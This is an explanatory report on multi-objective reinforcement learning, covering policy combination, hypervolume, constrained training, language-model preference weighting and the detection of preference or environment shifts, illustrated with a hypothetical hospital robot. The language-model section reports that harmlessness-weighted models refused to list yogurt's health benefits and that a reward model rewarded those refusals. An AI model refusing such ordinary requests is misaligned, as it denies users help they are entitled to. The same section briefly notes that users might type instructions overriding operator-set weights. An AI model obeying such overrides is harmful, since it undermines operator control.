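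A conditioned network also produces a slightly different policy for every weight, so nobody can test them all. At a speed weight of 0.37, the robot may behave sensibly, somewhere between its behaviour at 0.35 and 0.4, but the training method doesn't guarantee this.

### Combining stored policies in each state

A policy π can be stored with its successor features, written ψ, which list how much of each feature the robot can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. When the features are the objectives, ψ is the policy's value vector starting from that state and action.

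Multiplying the list by any weights gives the policy's expected score under those weights, without further training. The robot can then compare all its stored policies in every state and take the action with the best forecast from any of them:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \ \max_i \ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

This method is called generalised policy improvement. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, if the forecasts are accurate, the combined policy scores at least as high as every stored policy under the weights in use. Errors in the forecasts weaken this guarantee.

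Suppose the hospital has stored only A and C and uses equal weights. In an empty corridor, A's forecast of 3 more deliveries and 0.2 bumps scores 1.4, and C's forecast of 2 deliveries and no bumps scores 1, so the robot makes A's move. Outside a crowded ward, A's forecast of 3 deliveries and 3 bumps scores 0, so the robot makes C's move. The robot therefore hurries only where there is room, which neither policy does by itself.

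The original theorem guarantees improvement, but the combined policy may still fall short of the best possible one. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) solves this problem for weighted sums. It shows that, under mild assumptions, transfer with successor features is the same problem as learning several objectives. It uses a version of optimistic linear support to choose which policies to train, until the stored forecasts form a convex coverage set. It proves that combining the policies in such a set gives optimal behaviour for any new weights, without more experience. When the set is complete, loading the best stored policy is also optimal from the usual starting point, so combining policies is most useful when the set is incomplete.

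These guarantees apply to the weighted total and not to each objective, which is a weakness for safety. Suppose one stored policy takes a risky shortcut through the kitchen and another takes one through the lobby. Each shortcut adds three deliveries and one bump on average. With both weights at 0.5, each shortcut is worth one point, so the combined policy takes both. It scores better than either stored policy, as the theorem guarantees, but it averages two bumps. If the hospital's limit is 1.5 bumps, both stored policies are acceptable but the combined policy is not.

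### What hypervolume measures

Researchers often compare sets of policies by their hypervolume. They pick a reference point that is worse than any result they expect. Each value vector then defines a box with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the vector. The hypervolume is the total volume that the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

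$$\text{HV}(P, \mathbf{r}) = \int \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, \mathbf{p} \in P: \ \mathbf{r} \preceq \mathbf{z} \preceq \mathbf{p}\right] d\mathbf{z}$$

where P is the set of value vectors, r is the reference point, and the integral counts every point z that lies inside at least one box.

With a reference point of no deliveries and 10 bumps a day, A covers an area of 10 × 6 = 60. B adds 8 × 3 = 24, and C adds 5 × 1 = 5, for a total of 89. C is the only policy that never bumps into anyone, yet it contributes less than 6% of the total. If another method fails to find C but finds a version of A that makes 11 deliveries an hour, its set has a higher hypervolume, 66 + 24 = 90, even though it has no policy for an operator who wants no bumps.

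When the reference point moves to the hospital's limit of 2 bumps a day, A no longer counts, and the original set now scores higher, 13 to 8.

Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced each result. A network that ran A whenever the operator asked for C, and C whenever the operator asked for A, would have the same hypervolume. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the average weighted score at the weights the user asked for and the score at the weights where the model performs worst. The second score is better at revealing a neglected region, but it is still a weighted total, which can be good even when harm is high.

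### One planner for each objective

The fourth approach trains a model for each objective and combines the models at use. Its crudest form learns a separate forecast for each objective and takes their weighted sum. Abels and colleagues found that this performed poorly. The speed forecast is for a robot that hurries for the rest of the day, while the harm forecast is for one that creeps, so no single policy can achieve their sum.

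*TORA* ("train once, realign anytime"; Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) combines whole plans instead. It learns from recorded runs, so it needs no trial and error in the environment. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into a new example, here a sequence of future states.

Training has two stages. First, one general planner learns to reproduce the recorded runs. The researchers then make a copy of it for each objective and train that copy on pairs of short recorded segments, labelled by which has the higher total on that objective. Direct preference optimisation makes the better segment more likely and the worse one less likely than under the original planner. Neither stage requires preference weights.

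The user enters the weights when the system runs. Starting from noise, it repeatedly updates the plan using all the planners at once:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - \eta_t \sum_i w_i\, \epsilon_i(x_t, t)$$

Here x_t is the plan with t steps of noise left to remove, ε_i is planner i's estimate of the noise, and η_t is the step size. A separate model then computes the action that will take the robot from its current state to the next planned one. To add an objective, the researchers train one more planner without changing the others.

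The justification for adding the estimates comes from the ideal planner for each objective. If it may not stray too far from the recorded behaviour, its probability for a trajectory τ is the original planner's probability multiplied by an exponential reward for the return. Combining these planners in proportion to the weights gives

$$\prod_i p_i^*(\tau)^{w_i} \ \propto \ p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(\tau)\right)$$

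where R_i is the return on objective i and β controls how far a planner may stray. The right-hand side is the ideal planner for the weighted sum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, and the noise estimates approximate the slopes of those logarithms.

This result is exact for finished trajectories but only approximate for the noisy ones to which the system applies it. The method also ranks trajectories rather than policies, so when outcomes depend on chance, it can favour a plan that works only if a visitor happens to step aside. Li, Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty in highly random environments and with noisy data.

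Tests of TORA measured hypervolume on four simulated walking and swimming robots, using 501 preference weights for each. Most of these tasks trade speed against energy use, and none measures harm. Compared with the best of four other methods that train without preference weights, TORA scored higher on the ant (6.21 against 5.52 million), the half-cheetah (5.71 against 5.59 million) and the walker (5.16 against 5.10 million), and slightly lower on the swimmer (31,700 against 31,900). It roughly matched MODULI, a diffusion planner that does train with preference weights, on the half-cheetah and the walker, and scored slightly lower on the ant.

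The safety tests use six tasks in which a ball, car or drone receives a reward for progress and a cost for violations such as leaving a safe area. A normalised cost below 1 is within the limit. The table compares TORA with OASIS, which uses a diffusion model to generate safe training data.

| Task | TORA reward | TORA cost | OASIS reward | OASIS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
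| Car, run | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Ball, circle | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Car, circle | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Drone, circle | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Both methods stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while plain imitation of the recorded runs broke it on all six. TORA earned more reward than OASIS on the three running tasks and much less on two of the circling ones.

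However, Li, Mustafa and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the results. For each task, they ran the system at a range of weights, kept those that met the cost limit, and reported the one with the highest reward. The drone's run, for example, used weights of 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on cost. The table shows that at least one of the weights they tried met the limit on average in each task. It doesn't show how many exceeded the limit, or whether an untried weight would meet it. Selecting the best result from noisy measurements also overstates its performance.

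Even the chosen weights may not be safe every time. The ball's running cost of 0.92 is an average over three random seeds, with a spread of 0.22. If that spread is the standard deviation across the seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit. An operator who copied this procedure would also have to run the robot with some unsafe weights to find safe ones, which is fine in a simulator but not in a ward.

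The four approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Training | Storage | At weights nobody trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy per weight | One run per weight tried | Every useful policy | Runs a policy with known average harm |
| Weights as input | One long run | One network | Produces new behaviour, with no general guarantee |
| Successor features | One run per policy, with forecasts | Policies and their forecasts | Weighted total at least matches the best stored policy if forecasts are accurate, but harm can be higher |
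| Model per objective | One run per objective | One model per objective | Blends the models, with no general limit on harm |

### Putting the limits into training

With all of these methods, someone who chooses the wrong weights can end up with more harm in exchange for speed. Kim and colleagues' constrained multi-objective training sets fixed limits on harm during training and uses the weights to trade off the other objectives. It aims to produce a set in which every policy meets every limit and no permitted policy dominates another. If the limit is 2 bumps a day, a correctly trained set contains no policy like A, whatever weights the operator enters.

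CoMOGA trains one network that takes the objectives' weights as an input. For each set of weights, it looks for the smallest change to the network's parameters that improves every objective by an amount that depends on its weight, while keeping the predicted costs within their limits. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the algorithm ignores the objectives and takes a step that only reduces the costs. It repeats this for many sets of weights, then trains the shared network to imitate all the improved policies.

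Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots that had to match a commanded speed and save energy, with limits on balance, body height and footstep timing. In other tasks, wheeled robots had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. CoMOGA met the limits and had the highest hypervolume in every task, while two competing methods broke a limit in at least one task. CoMOGA became unstable when Kim and colleagues replaced its handling of limits with the usual approach, which learns a penalty for each limit during training.

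This is a much better basis for later adjustment than searching for safe weights after training. But the proof that CoMOGA finds an optimal permitted policy covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions, and it assumes that some policy stays strictly within all the limits. The robots used neural networks, so the evidence that the method works on them is experimental. The limits also apply only to average costs, so a policy that meets them can still exceed them on a given day. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the finished set may cover only a narrow part of the permitted front, because no update is allowed to make any objective worse.

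The limits are fixed during training. A hospital that lowers its limit from 2 bumps to 0.5 can't simply enter the new number, as it could with a new weight. It has to look for a policy in the set that already meets the new limit, or train again.

### Language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually score its answers with reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's judgements of qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Training a separate language model for every preference takes a lot of computing time. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and 102 GPU hours to cover eleven trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, even with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

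In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, Rewarded Soups. It makes one copy of the same starting model for each objective, trains each copy on its own objective, and averages their parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta^{(m)}$$

where θ^(m) is the full list of parameters of the model trained on objective m. A user who wants 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness gets a model with parameters four-fifths of the way from the helpful copy to the harmless one. Nobody has trained this model on that trade-off. The method assumes that blending the parameters will blend the behaviour, and it works only with copies that share a design and a starting point.

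Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, argue that such averages can underperform at intermediate weights, such as equal weights. Their system extracts a compact add-on from each single-objective model and merges these into further add-ons for intermediate weights, using methods that suppress conflicting parameters. Small routers then set how much of each add-on to use for a given input. Training the routers takes little compute, but the system requires single-objective models that have already been trained. In their two-objective tests, the system beat Rewarded Soups at every weighting. In the test of helpfulness against harmlessness, a method that writes target scores into the prompt did slightly better at a few weightings.

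The routers' training concentrates on whichever objective has the worst weighted result, instead of using a plain weighted sum. It can therefore reach trade-offs that no weighted sum can select, such as the hospital's policy D.

Averaging the models' outputs is another option. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained 15 to 32 specialised models and combined the scores they gave to each possible next token, in proportions based on a new user's feedback. Compared with a model trained specially for that user, the combination achieved 83% of the performance on a general question-answering dataset, 88% on writing prompts for an image generator, and 72% on sleep coaching. They also proved an upper bound on the loss from combining models, though the bound doesn't shrink to zero even with an ideal set of models. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than about 5 specialised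 models for images, 7 for questions and 13 for sleep coaching. None of the three tests had harmlessness as an objective, so they don't show whether a combination of safe models is safe.

Lee and colleagues returned to a single model that takes the weights as an input, which they write into the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, also chooses which weights to practise on. In each round, the program tries a batch of weights, shifts future practice towards those that the model currently serves worst, and then trains the model on the weighted reward. This counters the problem of neglected regions. On a set of mostly harmful questions, they compared it with Rewarded Soups and with Bone Soups, a 2025 variant that trains each copy on an uneven mixture of objectives before averaging:

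| Method | Models kept | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Score at worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 0.41 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO's lead is much larger on the worst-served weights than on hypervolume. It also produced the best trade-offs when reward models not used in training scored the same answers.

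A high harmlessness score can still be misleading. On a second dataset, with more ordinary questions, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but the independent one penalized them. As with a faulty bump sensor, the training signal was wrong, and this affected every method in the comparison.

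The user can also set harmlessness to 0%, because the training sets no minimum. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about animals to hunt for fun. The model lists some when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about local laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness. An operator could fix the weights where users can't edit them, but they are ordinary text in the prompt, so a user may be able to type a competing instruction.

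## Finding out whether preferences or the environment have changed

One winter week, visitors tread snow into the hospital and the floors stay wet. The robot's wheels slip and it brakes late. Every policy now bumps into people more often, and all but C make fewer deliveries (the numbers are again invented):

| Policy | Stored speed | Stored negative harm | Speed on wet floor | Negative harm on wet floor | Total at equal weights on wet floor |
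|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −4 | 7 | −9 | −1.0 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 6 | −4 | 1.0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| D | 6.5 | −0.9 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

The operator has only the stored columns, so under a limit of 2 bumps a day the operator would still choose B. B now causes 4 bumps a day, and only C meets the limit. The operator would also choose B at equal weights, although C is now best. C is best at speed weights up to about 0.78 on the wet floor, whereas on the dry floor it was best only below 0.25.

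Suppose the staff complain, and the operator concludes that they now care more about bumps. The operator lowers the speed weight from 0.5 to 0.3, but B still has the highest total in the stored table, so the robot behaves as before.

Correcting only the row for the running policy, B, can make things worse. If the operator enters B's new figures and leaves the other rows alone, A has the best total at equal weights, but it now causes 9 bumps a day. Under the limit of 2 bumps a day, the operator would choose D, which now causes 2.5. Evidence that B's row is out of date is also evidence that the other three rows are. Estimating those rows from B's logs is a separate problem that belongs with testing.

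Before changing anything, the operator should find out what has changed. They can compare the score on each objective with its stored value, check whether the robot is encountering unusual situations or outcomes, and ask people whether they object only to the new results or would now object to the old ones too.

### Comparing scores with the stored values

A preference shift leaves B's speed and harm as they were, so if either figure has moved, something other than the weights has changed.

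Daily figures vary, so the operator has to decide how large a difference counts. If bumps on a dry floor happen independently and average one a day, four or more will occur on about 2% of dry days. Treating every such day as a sign of change would cause a false alarm about every seven weeks. Eight or more bumps over two days would happen by chance only about once in 900 pairs of days, so a second bad day is much stronger evidence of a change, but waiting for it means a second day of injuries.

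Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a faster test for a trained agent whose policy must stay fixed. They first record its rewards over many ordinary episodes. Rewards at different moments are correlated, and some moments are much noisier than others, so a plain average can bury a small but consistent drop. Their test uses a weighted sum instead:

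$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{X}$$

Here X lists the rewards at successive time steps, Σ is their covariance matrix in the recorded episodes, and **1** is a vector of ones. Roughly, the formula gives noisy time steps less weight. The test raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. If the rewards follow a normal distribution and the reward drops by the same amount at every time step, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more changes.

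They set the threshold by drawing whole episodes at random from the recordings, stringing them together, and running the test on the result thousands of steps at a time. This shows how often the test would raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The simulated robots' rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed, but false alarms stayed close to the target of 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

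The gain over a plain average was large. In a pendulum-balancing task, Greenberg and Mannor tripled the penalty for using the motor. Their weighted tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the plain average never did. The weighted tests did worse when some rewards fell and the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, as happened with a longer pendulum. Running several tests side by side, including the plain average, solved most of this problem. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 recorded episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for a simulated running robot. At one episode a day, the hospital would need most of a year to record even 300.

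That experiment also shows why separate scores help with diagnosis. Raising the penalty for motor use changes the reward but not how the pendulum moves, so in this report's terms it is a preference shift. Greenberg and Mannor also changed gravity and body mass, which are environment shifts. Either kind of shift can lower a single reward number in the same way. With separate scores for motor use and balance, the higher penalty would leave both scores unchanged, because the same policy is still acting on the same pendulum. A change in gravity would usually change at least one of them.

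An operator can run such a test on each objective. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, but the same resampling can account for this if it keeps each episode's scores together. The test should also detect improvements, since a rise in a score makes the table as outdated as a fall does.

The operator's ability to detect a change depends on which policy is running. With B, the wet floor lowers the speed score by two deliveries an hour and adds three bumps a day. With C, speed stays at 5, and if bumps occur independently at 0.5 a day, there is a 22% chance of seeing none in three days. The hospital could run C through most of a wet week without noticing the change, then switch to A based on the old table.

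### Checking what the robot meets

A changed score shows that the table is wrong but not why. Suppose B passes 20 people a day on a dry floor and bumps into 5% of them, or one a day. If the floor gets slippery and the rate rises to 20%, there are four bumps a day. There are also four if the hospital opens a clinic and the robot passes 80 people a day at the old rate. The harm column is the same in both cases, but in the second the robot brakes as well as before. The operator can tell the two cases apart by counting bumps per encounter as well as bumps per day.

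Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. In the first kind of unfamiliar case, the agent reaches a state that it seldom met in training, or one where the outcome is inherently very uncertain. For example, a robot might see a wheelchair race down the corridor for the first time. In the second kind, the agent recognises the states and actions, but its actions lead to different states than they did in training, as when a robot brakes normally in front of a bed and slides. The researchers warn that an agent may be quite certain of its policy in the second case because everything looks familiar. Measures of the agent's uncertainty can therefore miss this kind of case.

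Their detector uses several neural networks that learn, from training runs, to reconstruct the next state given the current one. A large error means that the step was unlike those in training. The researchers measure the errors on a further set of ordinary steps to find out what size is normal, and the detector raises an alarm when every network's error is above the chosen cutoff. Because the cutoff comes only from ordinary steps, it directly controls how often those steps cause an alarm, although the researchers describe the method as guaranteeing a detection rate. A new kind of slip could still go undetected if the networks happen to reconstruct it well.

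Another drawback for diagnosis is that the same alarm covers both cases, so the operator needs a second measurement to tell them apart, such as how often the robot visited the current state in training. If the state is familiar but the outcome isn't, the way the environment responds has probably changed.

The problem can also be in the sensors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates sensory shifts, such as a change from day to night, from semantic shifts, such as a change in the friction of a car's tyres. A sensory shift alters what the agent observes but not what its actions do. The survey suggests detecting a semantic shift with a "safety wrapper", a separate program that compares the behaviour it observes with the behaviour the system learned.

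Detecting that something is unusual is easier than identifying what it is. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple detector that uses the last ten readings from each sensor. It computes their average, which reveals a lasting offset, and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the others, which reveals a change in short-term pattern. A standard anomaly detector then scores these two numbers against those from training. The method took about two seconds to train, while a competing method that computes 794 features per sensor took 20 minutes.

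They scored detectors by the chance that a random abnormal moment looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a cart that balances a pole, they added noise either to the observations or to the actual movement:

| Noise, by its effect on the agent's reward | In the observations | In the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Light (1% lower) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Medium (25% lower) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
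| Strong (50% lower) | 0.93 | 0.87 |

These scores are good, especially for noise that lowers the reward by only 1%. Noise in the movement, which is closer to a wet floor, was harder to detect. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open whether the detector can distinguish one kind of noise from another. They suggest that two simple features may work so well because different anomalies have similar effects on the readings. If so, the detector could still raise an alarm, but the operator would have trouble diagnosing the cause, because a fogged camera and a slippery floor would produce much the same signal.

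A simple test can distinguish between these two explanations. The operator can clean the lens, or have the robot brake on an empty stretch of corridor and measure the stopping distance with a tape. If the distance has doubled, the camera isn't the only cause.

The work needed to adapt a policy also depends on how the environment has changed. *Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Policy Learning in Multi-objective Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes an earlier multi-objective method that could adapt to changed dynamics as long as the types of things in the environment stayed the same. New types of things, or new objectives, required a significant update to its set of policies. Adapting to a wet hospital corridor is therefore easier than adapting to one now shared with a second robot.

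### Working out the conditions from recent experience

A robot can also try to work out the conditions for itself. Teoh and colleagues model this as a multi-objective contextual Markov decision process, a family of the multi-objective models from the first section. Each context c, such as a particular floor friction, corresponds to one model in the family. All contexts share the same states, actions and discount factor, but the transition function T^c, the rewards and the distribution of starting states can differ, so each context has its own Pareto front. The context stays fixed during an episode.

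If the robot can read the context from a sensor, it can treat the reading as part of the state, and the family becomes one larger model. If it can't, it has to form a belief about the context from its recent history H. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid H) \ \propto\ p(c) \prod_t \mathcal{T}^c(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where p(c) is the probability of the context before the robot has moved, and each factor is the probability of one observed step if c were true.

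Suppose the floor is wet on 10% of days, and the robot overshoots on 10% of hard stops on a dry floor and 60% on a wet one. One overshoot multiplies the odds of a wet floor by six, raising the probability from 10% to 40%. A second raises it to 80% and a third to 96%. A clean stop lowers the odds by more than half. The robot could therefore be fairly sure the floor was wet after a few hard stops in an empty corridor, long before it could tell from the daily count of bumps.

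The robot doesn't have to calculate these probabilities explicitly. In the robot and moon-landing tasks, Teoh and colleagues gave the agent its last two states and actions along with the current state. A hopping robot's current joint angles don't show how slippery the floor is, but how they changed after the last two actions may. The network can learn to use these changes during training.

With this kind of inference, the robot can recognise only contexts like those it has practised in. A robot that knows only dry and wet floors may classify spilled oil as water and expect the wrong braking distance. Two steps are also too few to detect a change that rarely shows, such as visitors stepping out of doorways without looking. The method assumes that the context stays fixed, which is false if the floor dries at noon. Finally, the robot can't infer a change in people's preferences from braking.

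Averaging performance across contexts can also hide safety violations. For each set of weights, Teoh and colleagues define one target as the policy with the best average result over all contexts. If floors are wet on one day in ten, B averages 1.3 bumps a day over the year, well within a limit of 2, even though it has 4 bumps a day when the floor is wet.

### How well trained agents cope across conditions

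To measure how well existing algorithms handle such families, Teoh and colleagues built the MORL-Generalization benchmark. Their main measure is the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio. They rescale each objective so that its worst value on the best known front becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. They then compute the hypervolume of the agent's results and divide it by that of the front:

$$\text{NHGR}(c) = \frac{H(G_c)}{H(F_c)}$$

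Here H is the hypervolume after rescaling, G_c is the set of trade-offs that the general agent achieves in context c, and F_c is the best front in that context. When the true front is unknown, F_c is built from specialist agents, each trained in that context alone. A score of 1 is optimal. The rescaling prevents an objective with large numbers from dominating, and the division prevents contexts that permit better trade-offs from counting for more.

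They tested eight algorithms in six domains, with five random seeds each, although some algorithms couldn't run in every domain. During training, the conditions changed at random after every episode. These are the best scores, averaged over the middle half of the results:

| Domain | What varies | Best algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | Gravity, wind, engine power, starting position | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
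| Hopper | Body masses, joint damping, friction | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | Body masses, friction | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 |
| Humanoid | Body masses, joint damping | MORL/D SB | 0.41 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Stage of the game | GPI-LS | 0.07 |
| Lava grid | Layout, starting position, value of each goal | MORL/D SB | 0.37 |

GPI-LS combines stored policies in each state, as in generalised policy improvement, and the MORL/D algorithms maintain a population of policies for different weights.

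Most of these scores are poor, even though the tests weren't especially unfair. Where possible, Teoh and colleagues tested the agents at the edges of their training ranges, not beyond them. When they kept one Mario stage out of training, the agents achieved almost nothing on it, although it looked like a mixture of stages they had seen. In one room of the lava grid, a general agent wandered until it happened to pass over the goals, while a specialist took the best route. However, the researchers hadn't adapted the algorithms for changing conditions, so the scores are a starting point for research, and higher ones may be possible.

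They also identify a likely cause, which is that many algorithms keep an archive of policies and delete any policy that another one dominates, without recording the conditions in which each was tested. In the hospital, a policy worth (6, −1) on the wet floor would be much better there than B, but the archive would delete it if B had earned (8, −1) on a dry day. Over time the archive fills with policies that did well in easy conditions. The remedy for a stored table is to record the conditions next to each row and compare only rows measured in the same conditions.

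A high ratio is also no evidence that the set still contains its safest policy. On the wet floor, C is the safest policy on the front but also the slowest, so its rescaled speed is 0 and its box has no area. A has the most bumps, so its box has no area either. An agent that found only B and D would therefore score a perfect 1, although neither meets the limit of 2 bumps.

### Picking the best weights afterwards

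The first section described an agent that leaned forward on normal ground and stayed upright on a slippery floor. That came from a further comparison on the hopper, where the usual single reward is

$$f = 1.5\,v + 0.001\,c + h$$

with v for forward speed, c for the control cost and h for a bonus for not falling. Teoh and colleagues trained a standard single-objective algorithm, soft actor-critic, directly on f. The multi-objective agents never trained on f as such, but several of them beat it by large margins on that same reward, in all six test environments.

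The multi-objective agents' advantage may come partly from choosing the weights afterwards. The researchers kept each multi-objective agent's best-scoring trade-off in each environment. To equalize the number of attempts, they gave the single-objective agent as many runs as there were trade-offs and kept its best run too. But repeated runs of a single policy differ only by chance, while different weights produce different ways of hopping.

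The choice of weights probably matters a great deal, because the best weights differed between environments. In the hardest one, they emphasised torso height and low control cost. A comparison could show how much the multi-objective training helps by itself if it used the same weights in all six environments, or chose the weights in some trials and scored them in fresh ones. The published result shows that the trained set contained a good policy for each environment, but the agent didn't identify it without help.

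A deployed robot has to identify the change in its environment. If the hospital copied the procedure and ran each of its four policies for a day on the wet floor, it would find that policy C is best, but the trials would cause an expected 16 bumps. Context inference could avoid most of these bumps if the robot could recognise the wet floor from braking alone and the hospital had already measured its policies on wet floors, perhaps in a test hall with padded dummies.

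### Asking people

A change in people's reactions may reflect a change in their preferences or in what they believe will happen. Suppose a nurse starts pressing the robot's stop button twice as often. The nurse may mind bumps more than before, or may mind them just as much but now expect the robot to slide.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this problem in economics and machine learning, where researchers try to infer people's preferences from their choices. Without further assumptions, behaviour doesn't determine both preferences and beliefs. Even when the beliefs are known, many different rewards explain the same behaviour. From any reward r, one can construct others that do so equally well:

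$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here h attaches an arbitrary number to each state, and p is the probability of each next state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking doesn't change. If the environment changes, p no longer matches what happens, the terms stop cancelling, and the two rewards can predict different behaviour. An operator could therefore have a model of the staff's preferences that fits every choice they made on dry floors but wrongly predicts their choices on wet ones.

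Rawat and Rust describe several ways to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs about the environment. If researchers know one, they can sometimes infer the other. For example, a study of professional tennis players assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and could then estimate what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. Researchers can also identify a person's reward, up to a constant, by observing that person in two environments whose dynamics differ enough. The hospital can apply this idea informally by comparing wards. If the nurse stops the robot more often only in the wet ward, the floor is the likely reason. If the nurse stops it just as often in a ward that stayed dry, the nurse's priorities may have changed.

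The operator can also ask people directly, but having them compare short clips is risky. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that a person who compares two unfinished runs also judges how each will continue. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and one clip shows it moving to the left-hand edge, away from the treasure. Two people who want the treasure equally can still choose differently, because one thinks that the grid wraps around, so the robot would reappear next to the treasure, while the other sees a dead end.

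They model the score that a person gives to a clip as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where r is the reward for what the clip shows and V is the person's own estimate of what will follow. They prove that, if people's choices are consistent in a certain sense with their preferences over whole futures, any r and V that explain the choices give an r that ranks whole futures correctly. The person's beliefs about the environment can be wrong, because the errors end up in V. An alternative model assumes that people know how the environment works, and it can mistake a false belief for a goal. In the grid, it would conclude that the person wants the robot to be at the left-hand edge.

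For the hospital, this suggests asking about completed results, with the old figures as a control. The operator can ask staff to choose between a day with 8 deliveries an hour and one bump, the stored values for B, and a day with 5 deliveries an hour and no bumps, the stored values for C. If the staff still choose B, their complaints about 4 bumps are what we would expect from their old preferences. If they now choose C, their preferences have changed, whether or not the floor has changed too. The question works only if staff judge only the figures, so the operator should leave out the names of the policies and any mention of the weather.

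Staff who aren't engineers also find it hard to say why a robot failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system to help them. Suppose a household robot has learned to fetch ceramic mugs and crashes when sent for a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. The system then changes colours, shapes and objects in the robot's view of the scene, looking for the smallest change that makes the policy act as the user did. If turning the glass mug into a ceramic one is enough, the material was probably the problem. The user sees the run with the ceramic mug and decides whether the material should matter. If not, the system trains the robot to ignore it. If so, the user wants something different from what the robot learned.

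In a pilot with five people who did not see alternative runs, nobody identified the relevant features better than chance. In the main study, 20 people each judged 12 simulated tasks. Seeing the alternative runs made them significantly better at finding the cause of a failure in all three domains, and they improved most in the domain with the most shapes and colours. When the feature did matter, as in an instruction to go to the blue object, people correctly rejected the proposed change 79% of the time.

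That leaves about one case in five where the robot could learn to ignore something important. The researchers also assigned the participants' goals, so the study shows that people can apply a stated goal, which is easier than noticing that their own priorities have shifted. The system needs a list of features that might have changed and a way to edit them in an image, and it searches by brute force. It also can't diagnose the hospital's problem, because Peng and colleagues consider changes in what the robot sees and what the user wants, and a wet floor can double the braking distance while looking just like a dry one.

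### Putting the findings together

Each check is ambiguous by itself, but the combinations are more informative:

| Scores against stored values | Situations and outcomes | Choice between the old figures | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Familiar | Changed | Preference shift |
| Match | Familiar | Unchanged, but people complain | Something that nobody scored |
| Differ | Familiar states, unexpected outcomes | Unchanged | The effects of actions have changed |
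| Differ | Unfamiliar or more frequent difficult states | Unchanged | The robot meets different situations |
| Differ | Odd readings, but normal stopping distances | Unchanged | Sensor fault or changed view |
| Differ | Either kind of change | Changed | Both shifts |

The second row is easy to mistake for a preference shift. For example, if the wet wheels squeal at night, patients will complain, but the cause is a change in the environment that doesn't affect speed or harm.

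Some cases remain ambiguous even with all three checks. If the bump sensor gets wet and misses three contacts in four, B's 4 bumps a day appear as 1, which matches the stored value. The drop in deliveries would still reveal the change with B, but nothing would reveal it with C. A person has to count bumps independently for a day to rule this out. The checks can also miss a rare danger. If the wet floor adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of knocking someone down the stairs, neither the scores nor the staff's answers will show it for months.

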